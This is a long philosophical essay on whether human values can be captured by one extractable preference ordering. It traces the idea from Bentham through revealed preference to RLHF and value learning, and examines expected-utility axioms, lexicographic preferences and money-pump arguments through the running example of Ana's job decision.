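# Whether human values can be captured by a single extractable preference ordering

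## What the claim says

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of a set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Economists use such orderings to explain what people buy, some moral philosophers use them to say what makes a life go well, and AI researchers use them to set goals for machines. All these uses assume that a person's values fit into a single ranking, which somebody else could discover and which it would be right to act on.

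Ana, a hospital pharmacist, has been offered a job that pays a third more than her current one, in a city six hours from the town where her eighty-one-year-old father lives alone. She could move, stay, or accept a smaller raise to work in the city one week in four. She has to consider the money, her father's need of her, her wish for harder work, and a promise she once made never to leave him to strangers. If Ana has a preference ordering over the three options, one of them already ranks first for her in light of these considerations, and she only has to work out which. Otherwise, deciding may partly consist in creating a ranking.

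The economist Amartya Sen attacked the assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists assign each person a single ordering and then use it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually chooses. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reprints. For Ana, the four could easily differ. Moving might be best for her, but she might think she should stay, and she might end up taking the compromise.

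### Four claims in one

The assumption contains four claims, and each of them can be true or false separately.

1. Existence: the person has a ranking of the options, without gaps or circles.
2. Coverage: that ranking takes in everything the person values.
3. Recovery: an observer can work the ranking out from evidence, such as the person's choices or answers.
4. Authority: the person, or whoever acts for her, ought to follow it.

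A preference ordering can exist without covering everything a person values. Ana can rank every pharmacist's job in the country by salary, with no gaps or circles, but that ranking takes no account of her father. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher of economics Hausman (2012) suggests that Margaret Thatcher might have objected to government health care on ideological grounds while favouring a stronger National Health Service on political ones. Those are two rankings, and neither reflects everything she cared about. Someone could hold that people have any number of such rankings but no overall one.

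Even if the ranking covers everything, an observer may fail to recover it. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) gives an example from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but falsely believes it is closed. Their preferences are opposite, but they make the same choice, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing what each believes. Asking Tony would resolve this case, but asking would not help with someone who misremembers or flatters himself.

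Recovering a person's preference ordering also does not show that anyone should act on it. The formal conditions on an ordering do not restrict its content, and Hausman points out that people who consistently seek pain and suffering for themselves could meet them. We might be able to read such a person's ranking from her choices and still not know whether a friend should help her get what she ranks first. Decision theory in its usual form does not answer that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

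In the other direction, the claims do depend on one another to some extent. If Ana has no ranking, nobody can recover one. But someone who denies that Ana has a full ranking can still think that she has part of one (for example, the compromise beats staying, but moving has no settled place) and that this part should guide anyone who advises her. Evidence against one claim is also not always evidence against another. Erratic choices count against the claim that a ranking can be recovered from choices, but they count against its existence only if mistakes and false beliefs cannot explain them.

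### Preferences, values and numbers

A preference ranks one option above another, with or without a reason. A value, such as honesty or health, is something a person treats as a reason for choosing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, because it contains nothing beyond the notion that one option is better. Health and honesty are "thick" concepts, because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. The difference affects how well an observer can predict someone's choices. Suppose Ana prefers staying to moving because she wants to look after her father. An observer who knows this reason can make a decent guess about what she would do if he offered to come with her, but could not do so from her ranking alone.

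The formal definitions start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that a person either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. She strictly prefers A when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists many other properties that such a relation might have, and two of them matter most here.

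A preference ordering is complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If Ana can't rank either moving or staying above the other, and can't call them equal, her preferences are incomplete. She may not have thought it through, or the options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good.

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Ana would violate it if she ranked moving above the compromise for the money, the compromise above staying for the work, and staying above moving for her father's sake.

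A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number and options between which the person is indifferent get equal numbers. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options has a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose Ana ranks the compromise first, staying second and moving last. Column u below shows this function for her ranking, but the other two columns represent the ranking equally well.

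| Option | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 3 | 100 | 35 |
| Stay | 2 | 99 | 25 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. If Ana's ranking had gone in a circle, no numbers would work, because moving would need a higher number than the compromise, the compromise a higher number than staying, and staying a higher number than moving.

Utility in this sense is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. In column u, the drop from the compromise to staying equals the drop from staying to moving, while in column v the second drop is 98 times the first. Ana's ranking gives no reason to prefer one column to the other. With cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter. Columns u and w still agree, because w is u multiplied by ten with five added, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaled and shifted version of Celsius,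 but column v represents a different state of mind. An observer needs more than Ana's ranking of the three options to get cardinal numbers. Observers usually construct them from her ranking of gambles, using the expected utility theorem.

Even a perfect preference ordering does not determine how much salary Ana would give up for her father, or what risk of his falling ill alone she would accept. As Hausman explains, saying that someone maximises utility means only that she goes as far up her ranking as she thinks she can. Utility is not itself a good that people pursue.

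### What "prefers" has to mean

Hausman distinguishes four ways people use the word "prefer". It can describe an enjoyment comparison, as when his dog Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry dog food. It can describe a choice ranking, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad and wants to know only which she chooses. It can mean favouring, as when a hiring policy gives preference to some group, but this sense has no bearing on what one person values. Finally, it can express a comparative evaluation, which is a judgement that one thing is better than another. These evaluations can be partial, with respect to a particular criterion, or total, with respect to every relevant consideration.

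"Ana prefers to stay" can mean that she would enjoy staying more, that she chooses to stay, that she favours staying in one respect, or that she judges staying better all things considered. The claim that one ranking captures her values requires the last meaning.

Preference cannot be defined as enjoyment, since Ana may care about things that bring her none. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's observation that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, with the chooser's own welfare just one of them. Nor can preference be defined as a judgement in one respect, which leaves out the others. Defining it as choice makes preferences look easy to recover, since Ana prefers whatever she picks, but only by making the idea uninformative. Hausman objects that, on this definition, the answer to every question about why David chose something is that David preferred it. The definition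 also leaves people without preferences over anything they cannot choose, such as who wins an election or, in Ana's case, whether her father stays well.

Hausman calls a preference a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is subjective because it ranks options as the person understands them, and total because everything that influences her choice, apart from her beliefs and the constraints on her, does so through her preferences. In ordinary speech, Ana might say that she would prefer to move but has made a promise, as if the promise competed with her preference. In Hausman's sense, her preference already reflects the promise.

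On this reading, the ranking covers the promise almost by definition, since a ranking that left it out would not be total. The harder question is whether such a ranking exists. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream will drip on his suit, so a ranking that holds across contexts has to rank complete states of the world. Ranking all of those without gaps or circles would require weighing an immense number of competing considerations against one another, and Hausman thinks that nobody can do this. He treats complete and transitive preferences as an idealisation that is close enough to the truth when there are few options, as when a buyer compares a short list of cars. This is a large concession from the philosopher who defends this meaning of "preference", and it makes the existence claim,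 taken at full strength, look false. A narrower claim about limited sets of options survives, but it is an open question whether Ana's three options are more like the cars or the states of the world.

A total ranking covers only what the person finds relevant. Hausman allows that she may be ignorant of important considerations, or that parts of the ranking may rest on whim. If Ana forgets the promise on the day she decides, her ranking that day is still total in his sense, but it leaves out something she values.

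Erik Angner and Sen both reject Hausman's account, but for opposite reasons. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Angner argues that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of this kind. He may well be right for someone forecasting coffee sales, but whether a claim about human values is true depends on what its defender means by "prefers". Sen wanted more structure, and *Rational Fools* proposes replacing the plain ranking with a richer apparatus that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. Hausman thinks Sen's several concepts of preference sacrifice the simplicity that makes the economic theory of choice useful. That is a good reason for an economist to keep one ranking, but a weaker one for somebody who wants to know what Ana cares about.

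### The claim as a working method

AI research has turned this assumption into a procedure called value learning, in which an AI system infers what to aim at from evidence about people instead of being given a fixed goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach "preferentist" and find four theses in it: that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences; that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility; that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences; and that a system serving many should do the same for their combined preferences. The thesis about behaviour assumes existence and recovery. The thesis about serving one person applies the authority claim to a machine acting for Ana instead of to Ana herself. The approach also assumes coverage, meaning that preferences represent values adequately.

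Researchers seldom argue for that assumption. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 87% used utility maximisation. The 87% is weaker evidence than it looks because the sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems from human preferences, and utility maximisation is part of that technique, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The 79% is a rough figure, since the people classifying the papers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

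In the technical work, a reward function scores single states or actions, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of those scores. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) give an example in which each step scores −0.04 and the ending scores either +1 or −1. Reaching the good ending in ten steps gives a utility of 0.6, and reaching it in twenty gives 0.2.

A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation. Ana's policy includes what she would do if the salary doubled or her father fell ill. An observer sees only the small part of it that covers the situations she actually faces.

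Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that ranks apples above oranges would explain the purchases, but so would an absurd one that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Since both fit the evidence, an observer who favours the sensible explanation must do so because of her prior, which is the set of probabilities she gave to rival hypotheses before seeing the purchases.

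## How one scale came to stand for all values

A utility function fitted to someone's purchases of apples and oranges only describes what the person chose. In the older sense used by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, an act had utility if it produced pleasure or prevented pain. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) began with the claim that pleasure and pain alone determine what people do and show what they ought to do. Bentham could therefore use one quantity both to explain behaviour and to judge it.

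### Pleasure as the common measure

Bentham listed four circumstances that make a pleasure worth more or less to the person who has it: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Two more belong to the act that causes the pleasure. Fecundity is the chance that more pleasure will follow, and purity is the chance that pain will not. The last circumstance, extent, is the number of people affected. To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures it brings to one person, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else it affects and adds the results together. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought a judgement became more exact the closer it came to the full procedure.

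Bentham applied the procedure to pleasure under any name, including profit, convenience and happiness. On this view, Ana's salary and her father's comfort differ only in how much pleasure they produce, and for whom. But he gave no unit for intensity. He argued that people already reason this way about property, since the price of an estate depends on how long the owner will hold it, how sure he is of getting it and how soon. He conceded, though, that nobody pricing an estate considers the intensity of the owner's pleasure, because that depends on what the particular owner does with it. His evidence from prices therefore doesn't cover intensity.

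John Stuart Mill agreed with Bentham that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, but argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, regardless of amount. He counted one pleasure as better than another if nearly everyone who had experienced both would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. This is a problem for Bentham's arithmetic, because no number of units of the lower pleasure would add up to the higher one. Mill also changed the evidence required, from estimates of how much people feel to the verdicts of experienced judges, who needn't say how much better one pleasure is.

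Economists wanted to quantify pleasure and pain because they hoped to use the amounts to explain prices. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, Jevons (1871) explained value in terms of very small quantities of pleasure and pain. Utility in this sense is a feeling that causes the buyer to make a purchase.

Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, proposed the missing unit: the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He counted all such increases as equal. He then imagined a "hedonimeter", an ideal machine that registers someone's pleasure from moment to moment and draws it as a curve. If h(t) is the height of the curve at time t, the person's happiness between times a and b is the area under it:

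H = ∫ₐᵇ h(t) dt

Two hours at three units total six, and so do six hours at one unit. A group's total is the sum of its members' totals.

Edgeworth admitted that he couldn't prove the units equal, but he offered an argument. If someone prefers one barely noticeable increase in pleasure to another, it must be because the first is more pleasant. But then the first is more than one barely noticeable increase, which contradicts the premise. The argument works only if people never prefer anything except for its pleasure, and Edgeworth dismissed other motives in a parenthesis, as either nonexistent or irrelevant to his inquiry. Ana's promise to her father might be such a motive. Edgeworth's measure also departed from people's actual preferences. Bentham had counted a pleasure's nearness as part of its value, but Edgeworth thought it a failing of imperfect minds to discount a pleasure merely because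 it lies in the future.

Edgeworth also saw that some mathematics needs no unit. If a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c, even if nobody can assign them numbers. He wrote that we can't count the units of happiness but seem able to see that there are more in one place than another, "and that is enough."

### From amounts to rankings

In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found that he could explain demand with a single ordering of a consumer's preferences, without knowing how much pleasure goods gave her. He needed to know only which combinations of goods she ranks above others and which she finds equally good. He remarked that the economist no longer needs the consumer once she has left a record of these tastes.

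Without measurable amounts, economists could no longer argue that a pound brings more satisfaction to a poor man than to a rich one. Robbins (1932) held that such comparisons had never been scientific, because nobody can test whether one person's satisfaction exceeds another's. An economist who says that it does has added a value judgement. Jevons had also refused to compare different people's satisfaction. Edgeworth objected, with good reason, that estimating one's own pleasures at different times involves the same kinds of difficulty as estimating other people's, so it is odd to allow only the first. A follower of Pareto can avoid this objection only by giving up both kinds of estimate. He can't say how much happier Ana would be if she moved, let alone whether her gain would exceed her father's loss.

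Robbins wanted to separate economics from ethics altogether. In his view, an economist can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want, and he rejected any presumption that "the valuations of the market-place are ethically respectable." Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds two arguments for the separation in Robbins's book: that advice about means can be neutral about ends, and that no "ought" follows from an "is". He thinks neither justifies a complete separation. He may be right, but Robbins's narrower point about prices still holds, since what people pay for something doesn't show that it is good.

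Robbins thought people's aims were inconsistent. He observed that they want low prices as consumers but security as producers, and that as citizens they approve of rules that frustrate what they try to do as savers and spenders. He compared this to having a split personality, and hoped that knowing economics would help people make their choices consistent.

In the theory of demand, consistency became an assumption about how consumers behave. Hicks and Allen, in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), had replaced amounts of utility with the rate at which a consumer would swap one good for another. Samuelson (1938) thought that even this version contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He asked why anyone should accept its assumptions about swapping, except that they lead to plausible patterns of demand. He proposed to start instead from three postulates about behaviour.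 Stanley Wong, in a study of the theory, quotes Samuelson's claim that he could recover every element of the earlier analysis from them.

The most important postulate requires consistency. Suppose bread and coffee both cost £1, and Ana buys six loaves and two bags of coffee for £8. She could have had two loaves and four bags for £6, so she has chosen the first basket over the second. Coffee then goes up to £3 a bag. If she now buys the second basket for £14, when the first would cost only £12, she has reversed her choice and violated the postulate. If bread had gone up to £3 instead and coffee had stayed at £1, buying the second basket for £10 would have been consistent, because the first would have cost £20 and she might not have had the money.

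Samuelson later called this approach "revealed preference". For Jevons, utility was a feeling, and Ana bought the first basket because she expected more pleasure from it. In Samuelson's approach, utility is a number that summarises her choices, and the first basket has the higher utility because she bought it when she could have had the other.

### How the summary became a measure of welfare

Concluding from Ana's utility function that she would be better off if she moved requires a further premise, such as that people choose what is best for them. Bentham's premise was that pleasure both moves people and is good for them, so evidence of what moves them is also evidence of what is good for them. Economists who removed pleasure from the theory also removed this connection, but they kept the word "utility", which made it easy to go on reading the numbers as measures of what is good for people.

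Economists who judge policies needed the connection for practical reasons. In the late 1930s, the new welfare economists tried to avoid comparing people by approving any change that somebody prefers and nobody objects to. This approach still assumes that giving people what they prefer is an improvement, which is an ethical claim. Mongin shows that their basic assumptions clashed with the separation Robbins had proposed.

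People have defended the missing premise by arguing that each person is the best judge of her own interests, or that her welfare consists in getting what she prefers. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the use of preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare and reports two standard objections. The first is that preferences may rest on false information. A man who takes a useless medicine because he believes it will cure him gets what he prefers and stays ill. The second is that people adapt their preferences to what they can get, so somebody with few opportunities may stop wanting more. Both objections show that the premise needs defending, but they don't show that preferences are useless as evidence of welfare.

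Reading utility as welfare became more tempting after 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct cardinal numbers from preferences between gambles. John Harsanyi went on to treat such numbers as amounts of welfare that can be added across people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite papers from 1953 in which economists were still disputing whether utility measures welfare or only represents a ranking.

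Ana's values may extend beyond her own welfare, since she may value keeping her promise even if it doesn't benefit her. Smart and colleagues borrow a distinction from the anthropologist David Graeber. "Values" in the sociological sense are people's conceptions of what is good, proper or desirable in life, while "value" in the economic sense is how much people desire a thing, as measured by what they would give up for it. Ana's refusal of a large salary is evidence of value in the economic sense, but it doesn't show whether she refused out of love, duty or fear of a new city.

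### From economics to AI

Economists had come to infer utility from choices, but AI researchers start with utility and derive choices from it. A standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), teaches students to build rational agents that take whatever action they expect to score best. The designer writes down the score, and the machine's behaviour follows from it. Utility therefore causes behaviour again, as it did for Jevons, but now as part of a program instead of a feeling. This is reasonable when the designer has a single aim, such as winning at backgammon or using as little energy as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers often extend this picture to people and treat a utility function as the source of their preferences. The theorems about utility don't support this, because they show only that a person with orderly preferences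 acts as if she were maximising something.

The vocabulary added to the confusion. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the word "reward" to experiments on animal behaviour, and much of the mathematics to control theory, where engineers assume that the measure of success is stable. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, AI researchers now use "reward" for what is desirable in itself, for a biological signal that promotes learning, and for the usefulness of a step towards something else. "Value" also has more than one meaning. In reinforcement learning it is an estimate of future reward, and in ethics it is a moral principle. Lambert notes that both senses occur in the same literature and that researchers don't always distinguish them.

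Human comparisons became important for tasks where nobody could write down a rule for scoring the results. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. No formula picks out the better poem, but a reader can say which one she prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compare pairs of responses like these. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, so that the responses raters preferred tend to score higher. They then train the AI system to produce high-scoring responses, so scores fitted to raters' past choices now shape what the system does.

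Edgeworth defended his rough estimates of pleasure by comparing them to an examiner's marks, which are vague but useful. Reward models can be defended in the same way. But if one rater likes a poem about a goldfish for its rhymes and another for its cheerfulness, they produce the same data, so the score won't reflect the difference. At best, as Lambert puts it, modelling preferences compresses many dimensions into one.

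Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name preferentism for four theses that combine several of these older ideas. They trace the first two to economics and decision theory, and the table lists the nearest precedent for each of the other two.

| Thesis | Older idea | Where it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences | Samuelson's revealed preference | Learning rewards from people's actions or comparisons; recommending whatever users are likeliest to engage with |
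| Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Predictions that advanced AI systems will behave as utility maximisers |
| A system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences | Preference satisfaction as welfare | Training an assistant to maximise a learned reward |
| A system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences | Bentham's and Edgeworth's sums over people | Pooling many raters' comparisons in one reward model |

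Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the theses as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The theses are separable, since an engineer might think that people are nothing like utility maximisers and still want to build a machine that is one. The fourth thesis also brings back a problem that Robbins ruled out of economics, because anyone who adds or averages people's scores must assume that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's.

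Smart and colleagues argue that developers substituted preferences for values because of revealed preference theory, which most of them adopted without considering alternatives. Their survey of 94 papers doesn't test this explanation. It classified papers by whether they treat values as "revealed preferences" or "prescribed principles", and a paper in which raters pick the better of two answers could easily be put in the first category even if its writers didn't know the theory. The survey better supports a weaker claim, that the field treats values as measurable. Smart and colleagues found this in 90% of the papers, and the people classifying them agreed on that question about 89% of the time, more than on any other.

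Lambert's history suggests a more mundane explanation, that developers used comparisons because they worked. He says that RLHF is mostly about improving performance on particular skills, and that its literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the older field of inferring a reward function from behaviour. If the doctrine of revealed preference had guided developers, they would probably have discussed its closest relative in AI more often. Some developers also disclaimed any larger ambition. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, wrote in 2022 that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Smart and colleagues themselves quote this statement.

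RLHF also fits the economic doctrine poorly, because Samuelson's shopper chooses goods for herself, while a rater judges text that somebody else will use. In this respect raters are closer to Mill's experienced judges, although nobody requires them to have experienced both kinds of pleasure. The engineering explanation for why developers collected comparisons therefore seems more plausible. Smart and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to calling the result alignment with human values, because that claim does require a theory connecting the result to those values.

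### Why people keep the single scale

Defenders of the single scale say that it makes trade-offs explicit. Robbins thought that rational choice meant choosing in full awareness of what one rejects, and that people often lack this awareness. Voters who favour a tariff on food, for example, see the benefit to farmers but overlook the losses elsewhere, and governments try to keep both prices and exchange rates stable when changing conditions make that impossible. But Robbins's argument requires only a list of what each option would sacrifice, not a common unit for measuring the sacrifices. With a common unit, people can also say how much of one thing is worth how much of another. This is most useful to an institution that has to treat many cases alike, such as a health service, because critics can then see the rate of exchange and dispute it.

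A ranking of preferences also lets people judge for themselves which option is better. If Edgeworth's machine had existed and shown that Ana would get more pleasure from moving, a follower of Bentham would have had grounds to tell her that she was wrong to stay. Someone who goes by her preferences has to accept her ranking. This appeals to people who worry that AI developers will otherwise impose their own values. But if an observer has reconstructed the ranking from a few of her choices, using his own assumptions about which of them were mistakes, it partly reflects his judgement.

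Finally, people can calculate with a single scale. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs to compare, but a utility function needs only 1,000 numbers, and one based on features of the options can also score new options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize utility functions, agree that a bare list of comparisons would be unwieldy and give little guidance in new situations, and that any replacement should be similarly compact. These are strong reasons to want a utility function, but they are not evidence that a person has one. A developer can fit scores to a confused rater's answers as easily as to a consistent rater's.

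Edgeworth made a bolder claim, that nobody with a systematic morality can avoid comparing amounts of happiness. He wrote that you can't spend sixpence for the general good without considering whether to give more comfort to a few people or some comfort to many. He was right that whoever spends the sixpence gives one of these more weight on that occasion, but the weights they give on different occasions may not fit together on one scale.

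## From a ranking to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions under which the weights a person gives to different things on different occasions do fit together on one scale. She has to rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. Write pA + (1−p)B for the gamble that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and A ~ B for indifference between A and B. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the four conditions, or axioms, in this form:

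| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | She prefers one gamble or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Her ranking has no circles |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C | Mixing the same thing into both gambles doesn't change their order |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between |

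Independence is the least obvious of these. Bowling and colleagues explain it with two coins that have the same bias. Both coins give a piece of chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should want to flip the apple coin, whatever the bias, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u ranks every gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

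EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function is unique, except that one can multiply all the utilities by a positive number or add the same amount to each.

### Finding the numbers

For a short list of options, the proof mostly consists of constructing the utilities. Suppose again that Ana ranks the compromise first, staying second and moving last. We can give the compromise a utility of 1 and moving a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between staying for certain and a gamble that leads to the compromise with probability p and to moving otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is 99% and stays if p is 10%. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of p. If that value is 70%, staying gets a utility of 0.7, which is also the gamble's expected utility.

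Now suppose her employer offers two uncertain arrangements. The first gives her an even chance of the compromise or the move. The second gives her a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of the move. By independence, she can replace "staying" with the gamble she finds equally good, which turns the second arrangement into a 42% chance of the compromise (60% of 70%) and a 58% chance of the move. The first arrangement is better because it gives her a higher chance of the compromise, and its expected utility is also higher, at 0.5 against 0.42. Any gamble over the three options can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and the worst, and its expected utility is the chance of getting the best.

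Ana's answer also rules out most of the numbers that fitted her bare ranking. Scores of 100, 99 and 1 would be right only if she needed about a 99% chance of the compromise to give up staying, and scores of 35, 25 and 15 only if she needed 50%. At 70%, if the top and bottom scores are still 35 and 15, the middle score has to be 29.

Ana may have asked for such good odds because she dislikes moving a great deal, or because she dislikes gambling with her father's life. We can't tell which from the theorem, so we can't conclude that staying gives her 70% of the satisfaction of the compromise.

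It also doesn't limit what she may prefer, and neither did the conditions on a bare ranking. It only summarises preferences she already has. If Ana has never settled how staying compares with a gamble on the other two, it doesn't supply the 70%, and an interviewer who insists on a figure may get one she has just made up.

People violate these axioms in experiments, but a person can also violate them on purpose. Suppose Ana refuses any arrangement that gives her father more than a 10% chance of falling ill alone, and picks the one with the highest expected raise among the rest. She prefers a job with a 10% risk and a £4,000 raise to one with a 20% risk and a £10,000 raise. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the job she chooses or keeps her present arrangement, which has no risk and no raise. Choosing the safer job now means a 5% risk and an expected raise of £2,000, while choosing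 the riskier one means a 10% risk and an expected raise of £5,000. Both are within her limit, so she now prefers the riskier job, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in constrained decision problems, where an agent maximises one quantity while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. A defender of independence can answer that Ana's rule is bad, because if the coin lands on heads, she faces the 20% risk she had called unacceptable.

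### A complete ranking without a utility function

Suppose Ana cares above all about how many hours of company her father has each week, and considers money only to break ties. This ranking, called lexicographic, is complete and transitive. If hours come in whole numbers and money in whole pounds below a million, it also has a utility function, since she can multiply the hours by a million and add the pounds. But when both quantities vary continuously, no utility function can represent the ranking. The economist Gerard Debreu used this kind of ranking in 1954 to show that completeness and transitivity don't guarantee a utility function.

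To see why, suppose there were such a function. Ten hours with £1 beats ten hours with nothing, so there is a gap between their utilities. The same holds for 10.5 hours and every other number of hours. These gaps never overlap, because more company beats less whatever the money. Each gap must contain at least one fraction, so every number of hours would have a fraction of its own. But there are too few fractions for this, because all the fractions can be arranged in a single list, and no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 168.

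Debreu's theorem rules out such rankings with a continuity condition on quantities, under which a small enough change in the goods can't reverse a strict preference. Ana's ranking violates this condition, because losing one second of company reverses her preference for an option with a million pounds more. If she compares gambles by expected hours first, she also violates the continuity axiom for gambles. She ranks ten hours with £100 above ten hours with nothing, and that above nine hours. Any gamble between the best and worst of these options is worse to her than the middle one, however small the chance of nine hours, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the middle option.

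Melvin Hausner dropped that axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one, as Bowling and colleagues recount. For a lexicographic ranking, each utility is a list of numbers, and two lists are compared one place at a time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes utilities of this kind for AI systems. "Non-Archimedean" means that no quantity of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

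Few people hold such a ranking strictly. Exact ties are rare when a quantity varies continuously, so Ana's salary would almost never affect her decision, and she would turn down a fortune to spare her father one second alone. Someone who says no money could make up for a father's loneliness probably means it would take a very large sum.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Philosophers have often defended the axioms with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with what she started with and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean in 1955 with three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains rank for a little less pay. But he prefers C to A, because the difference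 in pay between them is large. The candidate holds A.

1. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20. The candidate prefers C, so he pays.
2. The dean offers B in exchange for C and $20. The candidate prefers B, so he pays.
3. The dean offers A in exchange for B and $20. The candidate prefers A, so he pays.

He has his first contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

A candidate who knew about all three offers beforehand could avoid this. He would foresee that if he accepted B, he would then pay to switch to A. He prefers C to having A and less money, so he would stop at C. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, which he wrote with Wlodek Rabinowicz, defends a pump that works on people who look ahead.

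In this version the dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. The candidate can pay $20 to keep A. If he refuses, he can have B, and if he refuses that, he can have C. If he refuses all three, he keeps A for free. He reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between keeping A for $20 and getting B for free, and he pays the $20. Gustafsson argues that a longer series of such offers would cost him more than a million dollars.

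The candidate could escape by resolving to refuse all three offers and sticking to that. But when the dean offered him C, he would have to turn it down for A, which he likes less. Gustafsson rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, not on how the person reached them.

Another escape is to describe the outcomes more finely. The candidate may say that he prefers A to B, but prefers B to paying for A when he could have had it free. This protects his money, but if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, nobody could ever show that anyone's preferences are circular, and transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

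Even a successful money pump works only on circles in which every preference is strict. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that transitivity can fail in other ways. A coffee drinker may be indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, but prefer three lumps to one. She won't pay to swap cups she finds equally good, so the dean's method doesn't work on her. Mongin describes Gustafsson's attempt to extend the pump to such cases by replacing the cups with lotteries, which requires a further principle about lotteries.

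A money pump is also an argument about how people should choose. It gives the candidate a reason to revise his preferences, but it doesn't determine which of the three he should give up, and it isn't evidence that he had a consistent ranking to begin with.

### Swapping without a preference

Completeness needs a separate argument, because a person can be unable to rank two options without having cyclic preferences. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. Forcing a choice doesn't remove the gap, since the person can pick arbitrarily.

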